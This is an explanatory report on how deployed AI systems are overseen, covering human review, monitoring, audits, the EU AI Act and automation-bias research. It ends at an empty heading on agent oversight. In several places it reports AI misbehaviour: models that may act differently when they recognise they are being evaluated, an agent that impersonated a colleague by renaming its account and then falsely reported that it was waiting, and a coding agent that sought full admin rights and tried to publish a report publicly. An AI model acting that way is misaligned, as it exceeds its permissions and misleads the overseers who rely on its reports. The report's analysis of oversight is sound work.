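# Forms of oversight for deployed AI systems: review, monitoring, audit, accountability and transparency

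## What forms does oversight of a working AI system take?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to score job applicants, read medical scans, grade credit risks and decide who receives a welfare benefit. Overseeing such a system means finding out how it behaves in use, and correcting it, or the organisation that runs it, when something goes wrong. People do this in different ways. A radiologist corrects one report, an engineer tracks the error rate over a month, and an outside auditor examines the system against a standard. A regulator may demand an explanation from the company and fine it, and a journalist may go through the figures that the company has to publish. The word "oversight" causes confusion because it covers all of these, so a system can be under close oversight in one sense and under none in another.

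A deployed system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, people and procedures around it. The definition includes people and procedures because much of what goes wrong originates outside the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a system as deployed once it goes into at least partial operation, so a pilot project with real customers qualifies. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who is accountable for large language models (the models behind chatbots), identifies four groups involved with each model: providers supply the model, integrators build the prompts, document search and tools on top of it, deployers put the result into a workflow, and overseers supervise it.

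For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish the developer, who builds the model or system, from the deployer, who uses it on real cases. European Union law makes nearly the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". According to the legal definitions on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a company is also a provider if it has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. A bank that writes and uses its own credit-scoring software is both a provider and a deployer.

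Definitions of oversight vary in scope. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Someone who has the title of overseer but no power to stop anything does not meet this standard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, takes a narrower view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It concentrates on the operator who can step in before an output takes effect, on the ground that this is the last chance to prevent the harm. Much oversight happens after that point and is done by people further from the system.

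### Why testing before release is not enough

Rao and colleagues give several reasons to keep watching an AI system after release, even if its developers tested it well beforehand. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners and officials. Their work surveys what people in the field report, and some of the reasons are better established than others.

Test conditions are less varied than the conditions a system meets in use. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The European Data Protection Supervisor attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were rare in the system's training data. No test programme can include every such combination, and those it omits are likely to be ones its designers did not think of.

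Many AI systems, and language models in particular, can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one correct response to a test case doesn't show that the system will always handle that case correctly.

After release, an AI system or its surroundings change. Developers update models and safety filters, and deployers rewrite prompts or swap the documents that a model consults. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows for this in its definition of an AI system, which in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Even a system that nobody modifies can get worse because the cases it receives change, for example when customers start sending phone photographs instead of scans. A change over time in a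 system's inputs or performance is usually called drift.

The last reason is newer and less settled. Researchers have found that some models can recognise when they are being evaluated. Rao and colleagues think this raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in tests than in use. If so, more tests of the same kind would not show how they behave in use.

Oversight does not justify less testing. The EDPS warns that an organisation may neglect validation and put a poor system into service if it expects its staff to catch the errors.

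### Five forms

*Item-level review* is a check of one output or action, before or after it takes effect. A doctor who reads an AI-written report before signing it is doing item-level review, and so is a caseworker who reopens a refused application a week later. The timing matters to the person affected, because only a check made beforehand can prevent a wrong decision from taking effect.

*Aggregate monitoring* is continuing measurement of a system's behaviour across many outputs. Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories, from basic functioning to large-scale effects on people. Checking a sample of decisions can involve both item-level review and monitoring. Each check is a review of one item, and the sample becomes monitoring when someone regularly adds up the results and draws a conclusion about the decisions that were not checked.

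An *independent audit* is an examination against stated criteria by someone who does not work for the organisation examined. Stated criteria let others check the auditor's conclusions, and independence prevents the organisation from assessing itself. An auditor may examine the human reviewers as well as the software. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure might reflect a good tool or inattentive officers, and an auditor would have to look further to tell which.

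*Institutional accountability* is an organisation's duty to explain its conduct to a body, such as a regulator or a court, that can judge it and impose consequences. *Public transparency* means making information about a system available to the people it affects, researchers, the press or anyone. Writers often treat the two as the same. Chaturvedi and colleagues object to this, describing transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence". For example, a company can publish a full account of a bad system and keep using it.

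The table sets out who does what under each form.

| Form | What people examine | When | Who does it | What they can change | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level review | One output or action | Before it takes effect, or afterwards | A caseworker, doctor or other operator | That output | Is this decision right? |
| Aggregate monitoring | A stream of outputs | Continuously or at short intervals | Engineers and analysts at the developer or deployer | The model, its settings, the workflow | Is the system still working properly, and for everyone? |
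| Independent audit | The system, its records and the controls around it | At set times, or after an incident | An outside examiner | Nothing directly; the findings give others grounds to act | Does it meet the stated criteria? |
| Institutional accountability | An organisation's conduct | Mostly after a warning or a harm | A regulator, court or similar body | The organisation's conduct, through orders and penalties | Who must explain this and put it right? |
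| Public transparency | Whatever information is public | Any time after publication | Affected people, researchers, journalists | Nothing directly; they can contest, complain and publicise | What is this system doing, and to whom? |

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer, with invented figures, helps compare the forms of oversight. Its AI system decides 500,000 claims a year and gets 10,000 of them (2%) wrong. A minority group files 25,000 of the claims, and 1,500 of those decisions (6%) are wrong. Of the other 475,000 decisions, 8,500 (1.8%) are wrong. Nobody at the company knows these numbers at the outset, and much of the work of oversight is discovering them.

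Suppose the system reads €4,800 on a scanned repair bill as €480 and underpays the customer. Item-level review suits this sort of failure because a claims handler who opens the file and looks at the bill can see the mistake and correct it. But a handler reviewing files one at a time is unlikely to notice that the system errs on 6% of one group's claims and 1.8% of everyone else's. Aggregate monitoring can show that gap, provided the insurer records who belongs to the group and can find out which decisions were wrong.

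The insurer may have a poor way of measuring its error rate. Suppose it counts a decision as wrong only when the customer appeals and wins. Most people do not appeal, so the company's internal reports show an error rate far below 2%, and its analysts, who are competent and honest, see no problem. An independent auditor who decided a sample of claims again from scratch would find that the measure is faulty.

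Suppose analysts find a gap between groups in an AI system's results and report it in March. Repairs are expensive, the report passes between two departments, and by November no manager has decided anything. More measurement will not help, because the problem is that nobody has acted. A regulator with the power to ask who received the report and what they did next can expose the delay and impose consequences for it.

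Public transparency is useful for catching failures that nobody inside the organization thought to look for. Suppose an insurer's database holds an old address for one small clinic, so its AI system treats the clinic's invoices as invalid. Each patient receives a refusal and assumes they made a mistake. If the letters disclose that software made the decision and why, a patients' association that compares a dozen of them will soon notice that the system is rejecting the same clinic's invoices for the same reason.

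### Layers, and the human "in the loop"

The five forms overlap with an older vocabulary for people's roles in an automated process, in which the best known phrase is "human in the loop". *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, applies the phrase to any system that includes human feedback or intervention as part of its operation, a definition that covers almost every system. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, from the company Serco's glossary, distinguishes three roles. A human in the loop takes an active part in the decision, for example by approving a suggestion. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when there is an error or an exceptional case. A human over the loop sets the framework within which the system operates. Usage is loose, so a company that advertises a human in the loop may mean any of these.

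Gaube and colleagues offer something more exact. They separate the task that the AI system performs or assists from the oversight of that task, and argue that the oversight needs at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The overseer can halt, modify or override an output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with the way the system works over many tasks. A designer who notices drift can retrain the model, and others can change the task or the way staff work.
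- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer, for instance, might use patients' reports to order that the developers retrain a model.

Their hiring example shows how the layers fit together. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, using an automatic transcript. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager checks the sound and transcription errors for one applicant in real time and can ignore the score. A technician tracks the scores of different groups over time and can switch the scoring off. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them amount to unfairness and can also stop the system. They all report to one another, which is essential because a manager who sees one garbled transcript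 cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern.

Different members of the team filled in the framework's template for four fields: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, doing so revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This shows that the template helps people think, but leaves open whether organisations arranged in this way do less harm.

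The loop phrases fit the layers only roughly. A human in the loop and a human on the loop both belong mainly to real-time oversight, since both can stop a particular output. The output waits for approval from a human in the loop, but goes ahead unless a human on the loop objects. A human over the loop comes closer to systemic and compliance oversight, where people change the system or set limits on its use. Of the five forms, item-level review corresponds to the real-time layer and aggregate monitoring largely to the systemic one.

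The other three forms extend beyond the organisation using the system. The hospital employs the compliance officer, and the company employs everyone in the hiring example. Gaube and colleagues allow for oversight spread across several organisations, and they place their layers inside a wider set of safeguards that includes the law. But the loop phrases describe a person's position relative to a machine. They don't cover an auditor the company cannot fire, a court that awards compensation, or a rejected applicant who learns that software scored the interview.

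### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act combines several forms of oversight in its rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category for which the National Law Review's examples include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. They must also tell people when a system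 in one of the Act's listed areas of use makes or assists decisions about them. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance satisfy the monitoring duty by following those rules.

Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas of use listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III systems had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, and some recent literature still gives that date, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues. The legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national bodies that are to assess compliance were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that the Act's general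 application date did not change.

The amendment also strengthened the outer forms of oversight. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, may appoint independent auditors and impose fines for the systems within its remit, and it must publish its decisions on non-compliance. However, there is a sizeable exception for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, which come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

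## What does a person who checks each output catch?

Item-level review puts a person between an AI system and the people its outputs affect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things this person might achieve, each harder than the one before. In a handover, the person takes over a case the system cannot handle. In error detection, they notice a bad output and correct it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An organisation that adds a reviewer usually expects at least error detection, which depends on a series of steps, and a mistake can get through at any of them.

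### The steps of a review

In the insurer example, the system reads a €4,800 repair bill as €480. To catch the error, the claims handler first has to see the decision before the payment goes out. A handler who faces a list of forty decisions with a button to approve them all may never look at this one.

The handler also needs evidence that does not come from the system, such as the scanned bill. If the screen shows only the system's summary, "bodywork, €480, approved", nobody could find the mistake, because everything on the screen is consistent. The EDPS points out that a recommendation often rests on a series of earlier automated steps, including the choice of which data are relevant. A reviewer who sees only the last step has to trust that the earlier ones were right.

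The handler then has to judge the output, and may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. This bias is hard to measure because a person who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates of tumour cells in tissue samples, therefore collects two estimates from each participant, one made alone and one made after seeing the AI's. It counts a case as automation bias only if the participant was right alone, the AI was wrong, and the participant was wrong after seeing the AI's estimate.

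A handler who spots an error must still override the system. According to the EDPS, some hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Others feel unqualified to contradict it.

Finally, the handler should record what was wrong and why. If they just type in the right amount, this customer gets the money, but no one learns that the system drops zeros from scanned bills.

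When the steps work, the reviewer prevents the harm. People can also deal with circumstances that the system's designers did not foresee. For example, if a customer's original receipts burned along with the house, a claims handler will understand why they are missing, while a system that treats missing receipts as a sign of fraud may refuse the claim.

Review works best when the error is visible on the page. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying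 the task's definitions, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One figure was correct, but seeing why took some technical knowledge, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

So a reviewer at the insurer would probably notice the missing zero, but would be less likely to notice that the system had applied last year's exclusion clause. These rates may well overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher share than most working systems get wrong.

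### Does adding a person improve decisions?

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together than either does alone is now a few years old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something, such as a text. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

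The systems in those experiments predate today's models, so the size of the effect is out of date. The pattern matters more now, because AI outperforms people on many more tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors' use of AI, describes an early example from a randomised trial. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the model alone scored 92%.

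A reviewer who makes the average decision slightly worse may still be worth employing if they stop the few outputs that would do the most damage. Pooled averages of performance cannot show whether reviewers do that.

Wrong advice from an AI model can lead competent people to make more errors than they would unaided, even when their role is to catch the model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked which treatments they would give. On the conditions that an AI model mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's predictions.

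*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, the participants were experts doing a task that fitted their work. Many of the other nine used paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. This is a fair objection to much of the literature, including Beck and colleagues' experiment. It applies less to Jabbour and colleagues' study, whose participants treat such patients for a living, though they face less pressure when judging a written case than when working on a ward.

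Discriminatory advice is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They did not correct the bias, and their choices without AI suggest that most of it came from the recommendations.

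Telling reviewers that a system is unfair may help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants decided parole cases with AI advice that was biased to different degrees. Explanations about the fairness of the advice led to fairer decisions. But someone has to discover the unfairness first, and that takes data on many cases.

### Rare errors

The better a system is, the fewer mistakes its reviewers see, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with simulated airport baggage screening. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

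Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Experts had missed a much larger percentage of the same cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, than in that session.

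The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An insurer with a 2% error rate has the same difficulty, since the 2% consists of many different mistakes, some of which occur only a few times a year.

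There is some disagreement about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can go back and correct their last response. On this account, people often notice the target just after they have responded. This suggests that letting reviewers reopen a case they have just approved would be an easy precaution. The clinical results are harder to explain this way, because radiologists do not read mammograms at the pace of a laboratory task.

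All of these studies concern visual search. Reading a claim file is a different activity, so we can't assume the percentages apply to it, but the mechanism could well carry over. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated good experiences make users rely on a system more than it deserves, and that severe failures are too rare to correct this. Their argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it fits the search experiments.

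### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of combining people with AI comes from breast cancer screening, where cancers are very rare and experts make the decisions. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk examinations.

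*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. There were 82 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result, with AI and 93 without (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). That difference could be due to chance, but the results show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

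Several features of the arrangement help explain why it did well, though the trial did not test them separately. A radiologist still looked at every examination, and the image is evidence independent of the software's score. If the software wrongly gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still read the examination instead of two. Cancers were less rare among the examinations with the highest scores, which got the radiologists' extra attention. The radiologists were also doing their usual job.

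Showing radiologists an AI's assessment doesn't reliably help by itself. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also raised fewer false alarms with AI. The developers had set the AI to suit ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it probably made the radiologists more cautious about calling something cancer than they should have been with this set of cases.

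Another way to combine human and AI judgements is to make them separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so they could not defer to it. Examinations that the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This did better than conventional reading.

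Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The researchers could count missed cancers because these tend to become apparent within a couple of years. Few organisations have that advantage, and an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it again.

### Ten reviewers and 500,000 claims

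Suppose the invented insurer employs ten reviewers, who work 13,200 hours a year between them and check every one of the 500,000 decisions. They have 95 seconds per decision to open the file, read the claim, look at the documents, compare them with the policy and decide.

If reviewers catch 30% of 10,000 wrong decisions and never change a correct one, they correct 3,000 and leave 7,000 wrong. The 30% is an assumption, close to the rate at which participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot.

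| Claims from | Number | Wrong before review | Corrected | Still wrong | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minority group | 25,000 | 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 | 4.2% |
| Everyone else | 475,000 | 8,500 | 2,550 | 5,950 | 1.3% |
| All customers | 500,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1.4% |

This benefits 3,000 customers, but the minority group's error rate is still more than three times everyone else's, as it was before the review. Reviewers who catch the same share of errors in both groups don't change the ratio between the groups' error rates.

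A reviewer is also unlikely to notice the disparity. In a year, one reviewer handles 50,000 claims and corrects about 300. Around 45 of these come from the minority group, fewer than one a week, and 255 from other customers. Going by memory, the reviewer would conclude that most of the system's mistakes affect the majority, which is true. To see the disparity, they would have to count the corrections for each group and know that the minority files only 5% of the claims, information that no individual file contains.

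### What makes review effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation designing a review process can translate these into five practical requirements: time, knowledge, information, authority and motive.

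Time is the easiest to calculate and often runs short first, especially when the reviewer must approve a long series of actions by an AI agent. However, more time does not guarantee better checks. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and the time they took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between participants, slower participants were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures.

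A reviewer needs knowledge of both the subject and the system's weaknesses. General training in AI is not enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's errors. Claims handlers, for example, would benefit more from being told which kinds of documents the system tends to misread.

Reviewers need to see the original evidence, and ideally they form a view before seeing the system's answer. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers of important decisions also write a justification in their own words. This makes it harder to approve a case without thinking, but it takes time that an insurer with 95 seconds per claim doesn't have.

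A reviewer's authority to overrule the system must exist in practice as well as in policy. A handler who needs a supervisor's signature to overrule the system, but not to agree with it, will learn to agree. If the insurer then blames that handler for a wrong decision, the review has mainly protected the insurer. Ben Green has raised this danger about human-oversight policies in general.

Beck and colleagues tried to motivate half of their participants with the chance of a bonus for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small (75 pence, for the top 10%), and some participants may already have been doing their best. Attitude was more clearly associated with results. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than enthusiasts did, but they also rejected more correct figures. To test whether extra work discourages objections, the experiment required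 half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, but some of the rejections they avoided would have been mistaken, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers part of this list. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under a separate provision, deployers must choose overseers with competence, training and authority. The two provisions together address knowledge, information and authority, but neither sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to show that overseers catch errors. A company could satisfy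 much of the wording with a well-designed screen and a training course and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

### Testing the reviewers

Many organisations already have one figure about their reviewers, the override rate, which is the share of outputs that they change or reject. It is easy to collect and hard to interpret. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, then

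override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The insurer's reviewers correct 3,000 wrong decisions and change no correct ones, so their override rate is 0.6%. A team that caught only 500 of the 10,000 errors and changed 2,500 correct decisions would have the same rate, but it would leave the insurer with 12,000 wrong decisions, 2,000 more than with no review. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

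An organisation can tell these cases apart by planting errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which airports in many countries use for this purpose. The system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training.

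The insurer could plant 300 wrong decisions among the real ones over a year, without telling reviewers which they are, and intercept any the reviewers miss before they reach a customer. If the reviewers caught 90, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, plus or minus about five percentage points. The estimate would be much less precise for individual reviewers. Each of the ten would see only 30 planted errors, and someone who caught nine might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 15% and 49%. The insurer should also plant correct decisions that look odd, to find out how often reviewers change them.

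The result holds only for the kinds of error the insurer thought to plant. If all 300 planted errors are misread amounts, the catch rate will look excellent but won't measure how often reviewers catch misapplied exclusion clauses.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one image out of ten. When they added 50 images that contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Earlier results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked,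 and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planting errors is therefore a sound way to measure reviewers' performance, but it is less certain to improve it.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If 95 seconds is too little, the insurer can have people review fewer claims for longer. It then needs a way to tell which claims are likely to be wrong, and the obvious candidate is the system's stated confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, examined how well this works for 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit cases. The systems answered questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan, and gave a confidence level for each answer. Cases below a chosen confidence threshold would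 go to a person. The researchers picked the threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

The reliability of the whole arrangement follows from a simple formula:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the formula, about 84% of the answers accepted from it without review were right, against about 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five confidence levels across all its cases, and it could meet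 the target only if people reviewed every case.

No people took part in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, then calculated how low that rate could fall before the system missed its target. Reviewers had to be right at least 68% of the time in the arrangement with Sonnet 5 and 81% in the one with GPT-5.4. Those rates are demanding because the cases selected for review are harder than average. The results are useful for comparing systems, but an organisation would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on the results.

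Reviewers may also behave differently when a system defers a case to them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by hiding the predictions that were mostly wrong and showing the message "the model defers to you" instead. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, compared with 62% when no AI was involved, although the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. The kind of error changed more clearly, with clinicians failing to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, against 31% without AI. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

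Suppose the insurer's system refers only the least certain 20% of claims to people. The ten reviewers then have almost eight minutes for each of these 100,000 claims. If the claims contain 6,000 of the 10,000 errors, and the extra time lets reviewers catch 70% of them, they correct 4,200 decisions, compared with 3,000 when they checked every claim in a hurry. The gain depends on both assumptions.

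The remaining 4,000 errors are in claims that no person looks at. The system was confident in these wrong decisions, such as the refusals caused by a clinic's outdated address. The errors could easily affect one group more than another. To find them, the insurer would have to review a random sample of the claims that the system did not refer.

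## How can people oversee an agent that takes many actions?

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, so a reviewer has far more to check than one decision per case. Suppose the insurer gives its claims to an agent that takes 20 actions on each one, such as opening the file, writing to a garage, changing a record and sending a payment. That makes 10 million actions a year, and the ten reviewers, who had 95 seconds for each decision, would have less than five seconds for each action. Many of the actions also take effect before the agent has finished, so a check of the final decision may come too late to stop them.

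The insurer therefore has to choose what its staff check. They can approve the agent's plan, approve individual actions, inspect the finished result, or read a record of the whole run.

### Plans, actions, results and records

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which this choice would have mattered. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent used administrator rights to rename its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

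A reviewer would probably have seen nothing wrong with a plan to ask Alex, copy the code and start the server. Someone approving each action could have stopped the renaming. If a person had inspected only the result, they would have found no server, but would have had no reason to check the chat accounts, where the false name remained. The record contains everything, but it is 201 events long and was complete only after the run ended.

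| What a person reviews | When | What it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Before the agent starts | A misunderstood goal or a poor approach | Anything the agent does differently once it is working |
| A single action | Before that action takes effect | A command that is dangerous in itself | The purpose of the action, and harm that builds up over several steps |
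| The finished result | After the run | Whether the product does its job | Side effects elsewhere, and faults that the tests do not cover |
| The record of the run | Usually after the run | Where an error began and what followed from it | Very little, but it is long and comes too late to prevent harm |

Agents also depart from sensible plans in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases from the AI company's own use of its coding agent. In one, the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In the other, it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped both actions. Requiring approval of the plans would not have helped, because nobody would object to "set up read-only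 access" or "upload the report".

Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Half of the errors began in roughly the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, which is a reason for people to check those early. The annotations are only roughly reliable. People working with other researchers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the AI model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them.

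### What developers do in practice

Much of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from programming. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers' oversight began before the agent acted. They wrote standing instructions and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Then they drafted a plan with the agent and split large tasks into small ones. When the agent finished, they reviewed the result. They could also watch the agent work, but they rarely did, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers think this was partly because the tasks were small and the agents finished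 them quickly.

Reviewing the result was hard because the developers had not written the code and knew it only superficially. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts. So they took shortcuts. They skimmed summaries, treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about, and one released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

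Developers checked the agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Developers can now leave an agent running for hours on a large task, so not watching it is probably riskier than it was in 2025.

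### Confident reviewers, hidden defects

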